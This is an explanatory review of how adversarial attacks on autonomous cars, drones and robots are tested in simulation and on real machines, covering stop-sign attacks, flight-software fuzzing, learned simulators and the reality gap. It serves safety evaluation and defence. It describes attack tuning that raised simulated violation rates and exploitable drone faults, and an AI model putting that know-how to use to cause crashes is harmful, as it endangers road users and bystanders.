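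A high success rate per frame also means much less when the misses have to be consecutive. If the detector misses the sign in 90% of frames and each miss is independent, the chance of missing it in all of 40 given frames is $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%. At 99% per frame, the chance is 67%. Misses on a real road probably aren't independent, because whatever hides the sign in one frame is usually still there in the next, so long runs of misses should be more common than if they were independent. Simulating each miss independently, as the researchers appear to have done for SIB, may therefore understate how often the attack succeeds.

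The component-level score doesn't reveal this problem, even though it covers more than 40 frames, because it uses the best 50 frames from anywhere in the approach. Those frames may come before the tracker has started a track or when the car has almost stopped.

The third version of the software combined the camera's detections with a detailed map that included the stop sign. ShapeShifter failed against this version even at 10 mph, because hiding the sign from the camera didn't remove it from the map. This defense works only where the map is correct.

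### Later system-level studies

These results are dated: the attacks are from 2018 and 2019, the detectors are old, and the tracker kept signs in memory for a long time. Wang and colleagues list the settings of two open-source driving systems, and both drop a sign much sooner, Apollo after six missed frames and Autoware after five.

Their own study repeated the stop-sign test with better evidence about the camera. They printed full-size altered signs, filmed them beside a real road from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found them in each of nine distance bands. In the simulator, they started from the sign's true position and randomly dropped detections to match the measured rates. The tracker, planner and controller then ran as usual.

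None of the published attacks caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph in cases where the car stopped reliably for an unaltered sign. This result supports the 2022 finding, but it is not an independent replication because four of the five researchers had also worked on PASS.

Their measurements also show how misleading a component-level average can be. The RP2 attack had an average success rate of 71.2% across the nine distance bands. But its target, YOLOv2, couldn't detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, so five of the nine bands counted as almost complete successes for the attack. Averaged the same way, YOLOv2's miss rate for the unaltered sign was 66.4%.

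Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to target the distances where missing a sign affects whether the car stops. For RP2, this raised the success rate at those distances from 33.1% to 84.6%, while the overall average rose only from 71.2% to 87.8%. The share of runs with a violation rose from zero to an average of about 70%, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the attack and the speed. Published attacks had failed partly because their designers had optimised them to fool the detector rather than to affect the car's behaviour, so the failures were weak evidence that cars were safe.

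The results also depended on the car's settings. In one test at 35 mph, the original attack on the YOLOv5 detector never succeeded if the car could brake at 6 m/s². With gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. A car that brakes gently has to start braking earlier, when the sign still looks small and is easier to hide.

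The type of object also mattered. An existing attack that hides pedestrians from the detector caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs on average, and the redesigned version in 82%. The stop-sign results therefore don't show that attacks on detectors rarely matter in general. However, Wang and colleagues didn't test a real car, and all their attacks required full knowledge of the detector.

*MetAdv* (2025) was designed to take such tests from the simulator to physical vehicles. Its top layer contains the attacks and controls the test, the middle layer runs the simulation, and the bottom layer passes the simulation's control commands to a vehicle. The platform supports two small laboratory vehicles and commercial cars from manufacturers including Tesla, Xiaomi and XPENG.

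A person in the car or in a simulated cockpit can also take over, and the platform records how often this happens. Takeovers are a useful sign that something went wrong, but each one ends the test before anyone learns whether the car would have crashed. The published description contains no attack results, so it doesn't yet show whether the findings from 2022 and 2023 hold on these vehicles.

### Searching for failures automatically

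In the stop-sign studies, researchers chose the attack and the driving conditions themselves. This is difficult for a drone whose flight software has hundreds of adjustable settings, because researchers may not think of the dangerous combination. They can instead have a program search for it. The search needs a score for how close the machine is to breaking a safety rule, a loop that proposes new scenarios, and a rule for when to stop.

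*PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to three widely used flight-control packages, ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi. It states 56 safety and functional rules in a formal language that can express timing. Under one rule, the parachute may open only if the motors are armed and the drone is above a minimum altitude, not climbing, and not in certain acrobatic modes.

A simplified score for the altitude condition is $d = h - h_{\min}$, where $h$ is the drone's altitude and $h_{\min}$ is the minimum, calculated whenever the parachute is open. The score is positive when the drone meets the condition and negative when it violates it. A drone that opens its parachute 2 metres above the limit scores lower than one that opens it 50 metres above, so the search can use the score to move toward a violation before it has found one.

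PGFuzz first works out which inputs can affect a given rule. These may be operator commands, configuration settings or conditions such as wind. It then changes one of them, runs the real flight software in a simulator and recalculates the score. If the score falls, PGFuzz continues in that direction, and if no change lowers it, PGFuzz tries other inputs. Once the score becomes negative, PGFuzz records a violation and removes any inputs that weren't needed to cause it.

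In the parachute example, this process showed that ArduPilot didn't properly check the first three conditions. The simulated drone released its parachute while climbing and then crashed.

An older tool, described in Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *RVFUZZER*, searches for settings that the flight software accepts even though they make the vehicle unstable. (The two research teams have different lead authors named Kim.) Its score is the average difference between the state that the controller wants, $r$, and the state that the sensors report, $x$, over a time window of length $w$:

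$$\text{deviation}(t) = \frac{1}{w}\int_t^{t+w} |r(s) - x(s)|\,ds$$

The tool reports a fault when the deviation exceeds a threshold. If raising a setting starts to make the drone unstable, raising it further won't make the drone stable again, so the tool can search for the edge of the safe range without trying every value. *ConTest*, which tests ArduPilot and PX4, instead uses Lyapunov functions, mathematical measures of whether a system is settling towards a stable state.

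| Tool | Faults found in simulation | New faults | Acknowledged by developers | Patched when published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVFuzzer | 89 | 87 | 8 | 7 |
| PGFuzz | 156 | 156 | 106 | 9 |
| *ConTest* | 253 | 58 | 54 | Not stated |

None of these columns counts faults reproduced on real aircraft. When developers acknowledge a fault, they accept that the software behaves wrongly. This is good evidence in these cases because the simulator ran the same software that flies real drones, so a check missing in simulation is also missing in flight. But whether the drone then crashes depends on its motors, weight and the wind, which the simulator only approximates. *RoboFuzz* addresses this weakness by collecting a robot's states from both a simulator and the real world and looking for discrepancies.

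A fault is also easier to find than to exploit. PGFuzz reports that an attacker could trigger 77% of the violations it found by changing configuration settings alone. But the attacker would first need a way to change those settings, which the paper assumes is available because of known weaknesses in the communication protocols.

The stopping rule limits how many faults a search can find. PGFuzz found its 156 faults in 48 hours and might have found more in a longer search. If a search finds no faults, the $3/n$ bound for clean runs doesn't apply, because the program chose each run in response to earlier ones. For the same reason, the share of runs that end in failure is a poor estimate of how often a drone would fail in normal use.

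#### Adversarial traffic

Search programs that test automated cars often control the other vehicles on the road. In *VP-AutoTest* (2025), a platform that combines a physical car with virtual traffic, an algorithm makes the surrounding vehicles more aggressive if the car under test is driving safely. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025), Guo, Xu and colleagues trained an adversary whose aggressiveness researchers can set with a single number.

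Such a control is useful because almost any car will crash if the virtual drivers around it are reckless enough. Researchers may learn nothing about the driving software from a collision that no careful driver could have avoided. They have to decide what a real adversary could do, as they do with an altered sign or a false lidar signal.

### Learned simulators

Conventional simulators calculate motion from equations and draw the scene from 3D models that someone has to build. Building these models for a household robot is slow because the robot may encounter thousands of different objects, including cloth and liquids, which are difficult to simulate. A learned simulator, often called a world model, is instead trained on video and generates what the robot's cameras would see next.

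Google DeepMind researchers tested this approach in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). They further trained Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, on recordings of robots. The resulting model takes the current camera images and a sequence of planned arm positions, and generates the images that should follow. It produces views from four cameras at once because the robot relies on all of them.

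The system under test was a policy, the learned model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements of a two-armed robot. The policy planned about a second of movement from the first images, the video model Veo generated the resulting views, and the policy responded to those. The test was closed loop, although it did not explicitly calculate forces or friction.

#### Comparison with real trials

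The researchers compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of the policy and five tasks, such as putting grapes into a particular compartment of a box. People watched each eight-second video and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

To check whether the simulator ranked the policies correctly, Choromanski and colleagues used a measure called the mean maximum rank violation:

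$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,|R_i - R_j|\cdot V_{ij}$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $V_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator ranks policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A score of zero means the simulator's ranking is perfect. The penalty for ranking two policies in the wrong order grows with the difference between their real success rates.

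The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately on familiar tasks. Its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were lower. The simulator can therefore help researchers choose between two policies, but they can't treat its failure rate as the robot's.

The team also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, toys and backgrounds to the scene, and rebuilt these scenes as closely as possible in the laboratory. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that handling an unfamiliar object would cause more trouble than a new background, and that extra toys on the table would matter least. The MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation with real success rates was 0.86, although a correlation across so few kinds of change is weak evidence by itself. All the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made it harder to tell them apart.

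#### Safety tests

For the safety tests, Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction. Another AI model filtered them, keeping only those in which the safe action depended on both the image and the instruction. The team left out obviously dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate filter could reject these without simulation.

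In one scene, someone told the robot to grab a red block quickly while a person's hand was near it, and the gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team then staged these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

The study gives a strong reason to use the simulator to find problems, since each example led to a failure that the team could confirm on hardware without endangering anyone. It doesn't establish how reliable the simulator is as a safety test, because it doesn't report how many predicted failures were false alarms or how often the robot behaved dangerously in a scene that the simulator had predicted to be safe. The second number matters more for anyone using the simulator to decide that a robot is safe.

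The stated limits are substantial. The model simulates contact between objects poorly, especially when they are small, and in one video an extra object appeared while the gripper was handling something else. Episodes last only eight seconds, and generating consistent video of a minute or longer remains a goal. People also have to score the results, which limits how many tests a team can run.

The hazards in this study were ordinary objects in awkward places, so the results provide little evidence about deliberately altered surfaces. An attack that alters a stop sign may depend on fine details of the pattern, and Veo compresses images before it generates new ones. If the compression blurs the pattern, the attack could fail in the generated video but still work on a real camera. Researchers would need to compare results from generated video and real cameras before relying on a learned simulator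 for this kind of attack.

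## How far simulated results hold on real machines

Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways a simulation can disagree with the corresponding real test. In false confidence, the simulation misses a failure that occurs in the real test, which leaves a dangerous weakness in the machine. In a false alarm, the simulation shows a failure that doesn't recur in the real test, and engineers waste time looking for a fault in the machine when the fault is in the simulator.

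| Simulated verdict | Real machine fails | Real machine passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Confirmed failure | False alarm |
| Passes | False confidence | Confirmed pass |

Researchers can calculate two rates of false confidence from such a table, and a simulator can do well on one but badly on the other. The first is the share of simulated passes that fail on the real machine, which shows how far to trust a pass. The second is the share of real failures that passed in simulation, which shows how much a search in simulation misses.

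Researchers can also reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For example, if they count a simulated run as a pass only when the car stops at least two metres before the line, fewer of the passes will turn out to be failures on the road, but more of the failures will be false alarms. Lambertenghi and colleagues consider stricter criteria appropriate where false confidence has worse consequences, as long as researchers also report the increase in false alarms. Red teams usually have good reason to accept more false alarms, because they can check a promising attack on a track, but nobody checks an attack that wrongly appeared to fail in simulation.

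### What 235 studies measured

In May 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched a bibliographic database and found 4,195 publications, from which they selected 235 studies of the reality gap in automated driving. Of these, 103 tried to reduce the gap, 56 measured it and 76 did both. Some form of validation or measurement was included in 222 of the 235 studies (94%).

That percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the studies measured something other than the verdict.

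| What the study compared | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception, such as the share of objects detected | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Some studies appear in more than one row, but only 61 used metrics from two or more of these families. Nine used three or more, and three used all four. Among the safety outcomes, 26 studies reported collision rates and eight reported pass/fail results or how often the automated system had to disengage.

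A simulator's error, like an attack on a detector, may not affect what the car does, so studies that use several kinds of metric are important. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may leave the car's driving unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse the test result for a car that barely stops in time. Researchers therefore need to measure the image, the behaviour and the outcome in one experiment. Even the 61 studies may have measured two of these without checking whether one affected the other, and the mapping study could not count how many did so.

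The studies also used different references for comparison. In 55, the reference had real surroundings, sensing and control, and 50 of those studies involved physical experiments. In 40, it had none of the three. There were 105 studies on perception and only seven on how the car estimates its own position, which attackers also target.

The mapping study gives no overall figure for how often simulated and physical verdicts agree. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks of paired tests that report the full two-by-two table of simulated and physical verdicts and separate routine cases from those close to the pass mark. Outsiders can rarely compile this table, because 188 of the 235 studies report no public code, data or other material. Carmakers may have better unpublished evidence, which the search would have missed because it covered only peer-reviewed publications.

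### The same cases in simulation and on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) came close to providing such a table in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested an automated car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the site that they built from lidar scans and photographs.

The car had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. The experiment had four steps.

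1. The researchers described the scenario with three variables: how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated.
2. A program sampled values for these variables and ran each case in the simulator with the car's full driving software. It scored how far each run was from breaking a safety rule.
3. The researchers looked for groups of cases with similar behaviour and chose representative ones.
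4. They repeated these cases on the track, where remotely controlled equipment moved a pedestrian dummy.

Of the track runs that repeated cases unsafe in simulation, 62.5% (five of eight) were also unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the track runs that repeated safe cases, 93.3% were safe and none ended in a collision. If there were 15 of these runs, the fewest that give 93.3%, then 14 were safe and one was unsafe.

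| Simulated verdict | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 1 | 14 |

A track run was about nine times as likely to be unsafe if the simulated case had been unsafe, so the simulator was clearly informative. But the rates are uncertain because there were so few runs. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 24% to 91% for the share of cases unsafe in simulation that were also unsafe on the track, and roughly 0.2% to 32% for the share of cases safe in simulation that were unsafe on the track. These intervals assume independent runs, but repeated runs of the same case may be correlated.

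A simulator can miss many real failures even when 93.3% of its passes are correct. Suppose a team simulates 1,000 scenarios, finds 100 unsafe and 900 safe, and the track percentages hold for all of them. About 62 of the unsafe scenarios and 60 of the safe ones would then be unsafe on real roads, so the simulator would have missed about half of the real failures. A team that tests only simulated failures on the track would not discover these misses, so some of its hardware runs should repeat simulated passes.

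Two runs can also get the same verdict despite large differences between them. The car and pedestrian followed similar paths in simulation and on the track, but in one test case, the smallest distance between them was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres on the track. Both runs pass with a safety limit of 1.5 metres, but only the simulated run passes with a limit of 2 metres. The measured distances show how close each run came to a different verdict, which a count of passes and failures doesn't.

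This test involved an ordinary hazard and no attacker. The outcome depended largely on where the car and pedestrian were at each moment, and the digital twin was designed to reproduce the layout of the site. Simulating an attack that depends on how printed ink reflects sunlight would rely on other parts of the simulator, so the 62.5% and 93.3% figures may be far off for such an attack.

In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco and colleagues compared virtual and physical tests of small cars trained to stay in a lane. They used Donkey Car, an open-source platform for building radio-controlled cars at 1:16 scale. They ruled out DeepPiCar and JetRacer, which had no simulator to pair with the real car, and AWS DeepRacer, which would have tied them to Amazon's technology. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that failures found in simulation may transfer only partially to the physical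 platform. Finding this problem even on a small car with its own simulator suggests that it isn't confined to complicated vehicles, but lane keeping at this scale provides little evidence about how often it affects full-size cars.

### Why similar detections can produce different verdicts

Shen and colleagues included an attack in their measurement of simulator fidelity. They printed a stop sign altered with the ShapeShifter attack, put it beside a closed-off single-lane road, and drove towards it 20 times at 10 mph from 300 feet away, moving the sign between drives. An iPhone 11 on the windscreen recorded the drives. They also recorded one approach on a similar road in the simulator.

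They then ran the detector on every frame and compared its confidence that a stop sign was present in the simulated approach with its confidence in each real one, sampling 20 times a second. A drive of this length lasts about 20 seconds, so each comparison involved roughly 400 pairs of values. The correlations averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80.

The result is good evidence that the altered sign affected the detector in a broadly similar way in both settings, but it doesn't show that a real car would have stopped whenever the simulated one did.

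A constant difference between simulated and real confidences does not affect their correlation. If every real confidence were exactly 0.15 lower than the simulated one, the correlation would still be 1. But the detector in this test reported a sign only when its confidence reached 0.3, so it would find the sign in simulation and miss it in reality in every frame with a simulated confidence between 0.30 and 0.45.

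Two series can also correlate because both follow the same trend. A stop sign takes up more of the image as the car approaches, so the detector's confidence may rise in both settings largely because the sign looks bigger, not because of the attack. Repeating the comparison with an unaltered sign would help show how much of the 0.75 correlation came from the approach. The reported statistical significance doesn't settle this, because successive frames are nearly identical, so 400 of them contain far less information than 400 independent measurements.

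The order of the missed frames also matters, because the tracker in the simulated driving system deleted the sign only after 40 misses in a row. Two approaches to the sign could differ in one frame out of 400 and have a correlation close to 1, but if a detection in that frame interrupted a run of 40 misses, the tracker would keep the sign in one approach and delete it in the other.

Finally, the driving software did not control the real car's braking at the sign. All the real drives were at 10 mph, the only speed at which ShapeShifter made the simulated car cross the line, so the experiment did not test the simulated results at 15 to 30 mph on a real car. The phone's camera may also have responded to the sign differently from an automated car's camera.

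Researchers could feed the detections from the same recordings to the tracker and check whether it was still tracking the sign at the point where the car should begin to brake. This would work because the car travels at a constant speed until that point, whether or not the software is in control. It would give them 20 results to compare with the simulator's, without another drive. Testing what happens after the car starts to brake would still require a closed loop.

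The Veo simulator for robots has a similar limitation, so a pass mark based on its success rates would also be unreliable.

### When simulators disagree

Different simulators can produce conflicting results for the same driving system, as the detailed and simple ones often did in the *SimFusion* experiments. When two simulators give different results for a repeatable outcome, at least one must be wrong, so the conflict is a useful warning even before any test in a real car.

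Some researchers use several simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe "digital siblings", which combines the predictions of different simulators, and MultiSim, which searches for failures across them. They caution that simulators can agree with each other without matching physical outcomes.

The value of a second simulator depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two simulators each miss 20% of real failures. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 4% of failures. But if neither models lens flare, both will miss every failure that lens flare causes, and a third simulator with the same omission won't help. For an attack that exploits a physical effect, researchers should check whether any of the simulators models that effect before they count how many agree.

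#### The same test, run twice

Repeated simulations of the same test can also give different results. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this non-determinism or flakiness, and distinguish it from the reality gap. It can come from the simulator or from the driving software. Fremont and colleagues used a simulator that is deterministic if the driving software is, but their driving software was not, so repeated simulations of one test case varied. The variation was smaller than the difference between simulation and track.

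Random variation affects how researchers should read a table of paired verdicts. If a car fails a test with probability $p$ in simulation and $q$ in reality, and the runs are independent, the chance that one simulated run and one real run give different verdicts is

$$P(\text{disagree}) = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

Even if the simulator is perfect, a test case that is unsafe in 30% of runs both in simulation and on the track will have different outcomes in a single simulated run and a single track run 42% of the time. Some of the three unsafe cases that did not recur on the track in Fremont's experiment may therefore reflect chance rather than simulator error.

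Researchers can check a simulated result by repeating the case both in simulation and on a real machine, then comparing failure rates. Repeats are easy to run in simulation, but a few runs on a track can't establish that a simulated failure was a false alarm. A car that fails in 30% of runs still has a 34% chance of completing three track runs without a failure. Recording a continuous measurement, such as the distance at which the car stopped, also helps because it gives more information per run than a pass or fail.

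However often researchers repeat a simulation, its modelling errors remain, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Researchers can use a small number of paired real and simulated runs to correct the average of a large number of simulated ones. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted this technique, called a control variate, to vehicles and robots.

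Suppose that a team wants to know how far past the line a car stops on average when it meets an altered sign. It tests $n$ scenarios both on the track and in simulation. In scenario $i$, the real distance is $F_i$ and the simulated distance is $G_i$. It then simulates $k$ further scenarios, with results $G'_j$, that it never tests on the track. The corrected estimate of the real average is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F_i - \beta G_i\right) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

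The formula starts from the average of the real results and adjusts it according to whether the track scenarios were easier or harder than usual in simulation. The coefficient $\beta$ determines how strongly the simulated results affect the estimate.

Suppose the car stops an average of 0.5 metres past the line in 20 track runs. The simulated average is 0.4 metres for the same 20 scenarios and 0.6 metres for 2,000 others, so the track scenarios were apparently easier by an average of 0.2 metres. If $\beta$ is 1, the corrected estimate is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 metres.

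For this to work, scenarios with larger distances in simulation must also tend to have larger distances in reality. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate. If it understated every distance by 0.1 metres, both simulated averages would fall by 0.1 metres and the correction would stay the same.

#### How much the simulated runs are worth

With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the corrected estimate is

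$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{k}{k+n}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the real and simulated results across scenarios. Without simulation, the variance would be $\mathrm{Var}(F)/n$. When simulated runs are plentiful, $k/(k+n)$ approaches 1 and the variance falls to $(1-\rho^2)$ times that value.

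At a correlation of 0.8, the remaining variance is 36% of the original. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of runs, 20 physical runs give the same precision as $20/0.36$, or about 56, runs at the original variance. The table gives the equivalent number of runs for other correlations.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Value of 20 paired runs with 200 extra simulated runs | With unlimited simulated runs |
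|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22 real runs | 22 real runs |
| 0.5 | 26 | 27 |
| 0.8 | 48 | 56 |
| 0.9 | 76 | 105 |
| 0.95 | 111 | 205 |

A moderate correlation between simulated and real results helps very little. Beyond a certain point, improving the simulator helps more than running it more times.

In this formula, $\rho$ describes how final results vary from one scenario to another. The 0.75 from the stop-sign measurement is not a suitable value for it, because that number describes how the detector's confidence varied from frame to frame within a drive. The track counts from Fremont and colleagues are a closer match. If unsafe runs count as 1 and safe runs as 0, and the second row of the table is right, the correlation is about 0.61. At that value, 20 paired runs would be worth at most 32. The estimate is rough because the researchers chose the cases deliberately, and a different mix would change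 the correlation.

#### Results on cars and a walking robot

Luo and colleagues tested the method using data from real car drives and a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives from their sensor logs. For junctions, they had 138 real drives with matching simulations and 781 additional simulated drives. They estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle, for which the real and simulated values had a correlation of 0.995. The method reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%, so the team would have needed 807 real drives for the same precision without simulation. On curved roads, with 75 pairs and 423 additional simulations, the variance of the same estimate fell by 69.5%.

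These conditions favour a high correlation, because the simulator reconstructed the same drives that the researchers compared it with, and the same version of the driving policy controlled the car in both the simulated and the real drives. A red team studying a new attack may have no recordings of it. The team would then need to stage the attack on the track to get any pairs of simulated and real drives, and the correlation could be much lower.

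In one case from the same study, the simulator was almost useless. The researchers commanded a four-legged robot to walk at different velocities and measured how far it deviated from each command over two seconds. With 200 pairs and 400 additional simulated runs, the correction reduced the variance by less than 1% because the correlation was only 0.07.

Luo and colleagues then trained a model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded velocity. Training it on 50 of the pairs raised the correlation to 0.62, but those pairs could no longer be used in the estimate itself, and the total variance fell by only 6%. For the better of two versions, which used 40 pairs for training, they say that achieving this reduction with real tests alone would have taken 38% more tests. But variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so a 6% reduction corresponds to only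 about 6% more tests.

Safety outcomes may be harder to predict than ordinary driving. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues used open-loop simulations, which take less compute, to improve estimates from closed-loop ones. The results of the two kinds of simulation had a correlation of 0.79 for average deviation from the expected path near long vehicles, but about 0.43 for how often the time to collision fell below one second at junctions. These measures come from different traffic situations, so the comparison isn't strict. With a correlation of 0.43, 20 closed-loop runs paired with open-loop ones give an estimate about as precise as 25 closed-loop runs alone.

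#### What the method assumes

The researchers have to estimate $\rho$ from the pairs, and 20 pairs are too few to do so precisely. If the measured correlation is 0.8 and the data are roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.92. The 20 runs could then be worth from 29 to 127 runs, and a team should report this range, not just the single estimate of 56.

The method is also unreliable when failures are rare. If all 20 track runs finish without a failure, the real results don't vary, so the formula gives a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty. But 20 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 14%. Luo and colleagues limit their method to averages and leave extreme outcomes to future work.

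Most importantly, the formula assumes that the real and simulated scenarios are independent random samples from the conditions of interest. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, people tend to collect interesting or dangerous scenarios. If the team knows how much more likely it was to select each dangerous scenario, it may be able to correct for the bias by weighting them less.

An adaptive attacker violates the assumption in a way that reweighting can't fix, because the attacks don't come from a fixed distribution. The attacker watches how the machine responds, changes the attack, and repeats whatever worked. Suppose a car handles 99% of lighting conditions correctly and always fails in the remaining 1%, when the sun shines into the lens. An accurate estimate of its average failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who waits for that light succeeds every time.

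A search in simulation favours scenarios with bad simulated outcomes, including those that are bad only because of a quirk in the simulator. The worst hundred scenarios from a long search will probably include more false alarms than a hundred random ones, so a correlation between simulated and real outcomes measured on random scenarios will make the search results look more reliable than they are.

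A red team can still use the method if it separates finding an attack from measuring it. The team can search as adaptively as it likes, then stop changing the attack. It then defines the range of speeds, weather and light that its claim covers, draws scenarios from that range at random, and tests a random subset of them on hardware. The corrected average applies only to that attack in those conditions, not to attacks designed later.

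### Choosing which cases to repeat on hardware

Choosing simulated tests at random to repeat on hardware suits estimating an average, but a team may pick specific tests for other purposes. Repeating simulated failures shows which attacks also work on the real machine, and repeating simulated passes can reveal failures that the simulator missed. Tests close to the pass mark are useful to repeat because a small simulator error can change their result.

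Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest leaving a verdict unresolved when plausible simulator errors could change it. If a simulated car stops 0.3 metres before the line and earlier paired tests found errors of up to 0.5 metres, the simulation can't show whether a real car would cross. Such cases are good candidates for track testing. If the simulated car stops 3 metres before the line, an error of that size wouldn't change the verdict, provided that the earlier tests covered the relevant conditions.

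Paired simulation and physical tests remain valid only for the system and conditions in which researchers ran them. Retraining the driving software, replacing a sensor or updating the simulator can change which errors matter. A simulator update may also improve accuracy in some conditions and reduce it in others. Since repeating every physical test may be unnecessary, Lambertenghi and colleagues propose working out which claims a change affects and repeating the tests for those. Nobody has established how reliably researchers can identify the affected claims, so the team also calls for experiments that compare selective retesting with a full repeat and count the changed verdicts that selective retesting misses.

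A team that publishes paired simulation and hardware results should report random cases separately from hand-picked failures. If it combines them in a single percentage, readers can't tell how much the result reflects the simulator and how much it reflects the choice of cases. The team should also report how many times it ran each case, how it defined failure, and whether it adjusted the simulator after seeing the physical results, since agreement on cases used for adjustment is weaker evidence than agreement on new ones.

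### What assessors require of simulation evidence

Regulators and safety assessors face the same problem when a manufacturer submits simulated tests. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which develops international vehicle regulations, has published guidelines on a New Assessment/Test Method (NATM) for automated driving. The guidelines address the credibility of the whole chain of simulation tools. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, they recommend comparing virtual results with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios compared.

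For the altered stop sign, a manufacturer might compare simulator and track results at 10 and 20 mph in dry weather. It would then need a separate justification for using the simulator's results at 30 mph in the rain, one that accounts for longer braking distances, wet tyres and raindrops on the camera lens.

The requirement is sensible, but it leaves open three questions that Lambertenghi and colleagues raise: which physical comparisons are sufficient for a given claim, how far the evidence extends beyond them, and how the remaining uncertainty should affect acceptance. They want researchers to turn the aims of the UN guidelines into measurable criteria, such as the largest acceptable error in stopping distance for a particular test.

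Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, also combines checks on the simulation model with physical tests. Its procedure lets manufacturers use idealised perception, in which the simulated car doesn't have to detect objects from realistic sensor data. This can be reasonable for testing how a car brakes or steers once it has identified a hazard. But an altered stop sign works by preventing the car from recognising the sign, so a simulation with idealised perception would not reveal the attack.

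ASAM, a standards organisation for vehicle development, is working on a common format for exchanging information about simulation quality. This would make it easier for a red team to see which effects a supplier's sensor model includes and under what conditions the supplier tested it. The team would still need to establish that the measured quality is relevant to its own verdicts, because a camera model that accurately reproduces ordinary road scenes may never have been tested with a sign designed to deceive it.

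## How tests on real machines are run

Researchers mostly reserve hardware for work a simulator can't do alone: confirming simulated failures, measuring what an attacker can physically achieve, and testing commercial products whose software they can't copy into a simulator. Testing these products sometimes reveals behaviour nobody had thought to simulate.

### Four cars on a car-park roof

Many new cars read traffic signs with a camera behind the windscreen and display them to the driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on these commercial systems. Only two earlier studies had tested such attacks on a commercial car, and each used one car model and made one attempt per attack.

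The team borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The paper doesn't name the exact models because of an agreement with the manufacturers. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs. One car recognised both, so there were five pairs of car and sign.

The researchers chose three attacks that hide a sign from the detector: RP2 and SIB, which the 2022 simulator study also used, and a newer one called FTE. They didn't know what software the cars ran, so they designed each attack against two publicly available detectors and tested whether it also worked on the cars. With five pairs, three attacks and two detectors, there were 30 combinations.

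In each run, someone drove towards the sign at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to react to it. The test therefore covered the whole sign-recognition system but not braking.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar detectors in the original paper | Successful combinations on the commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
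| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, and both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The other 28 failed every time, including all those that used the attack with the highest published success rate. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

Errors in recreating the attacks probably don't explain these failures. The original code wasn't public, but the team consulted the original researchers and came close to or exceeded the published success rates on the detectors the attacks targeted. Map data can't explain the failures either, because no map included signs the team put up temporarily on a roof.

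Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it uses the total sales of five brands. The team tested only one model from each of four brands, and a brand may use different systems in different models.

### Cars that remember where a sign stood

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers parked each car and showed it an unaltered sign for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past where it had been.

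Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, even after a minute, and stopped doing so only once they had passed its position. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. The trackers in the earlier simulator studies stopped tracking a sign within seconds, so those tests could not have shown this effect.

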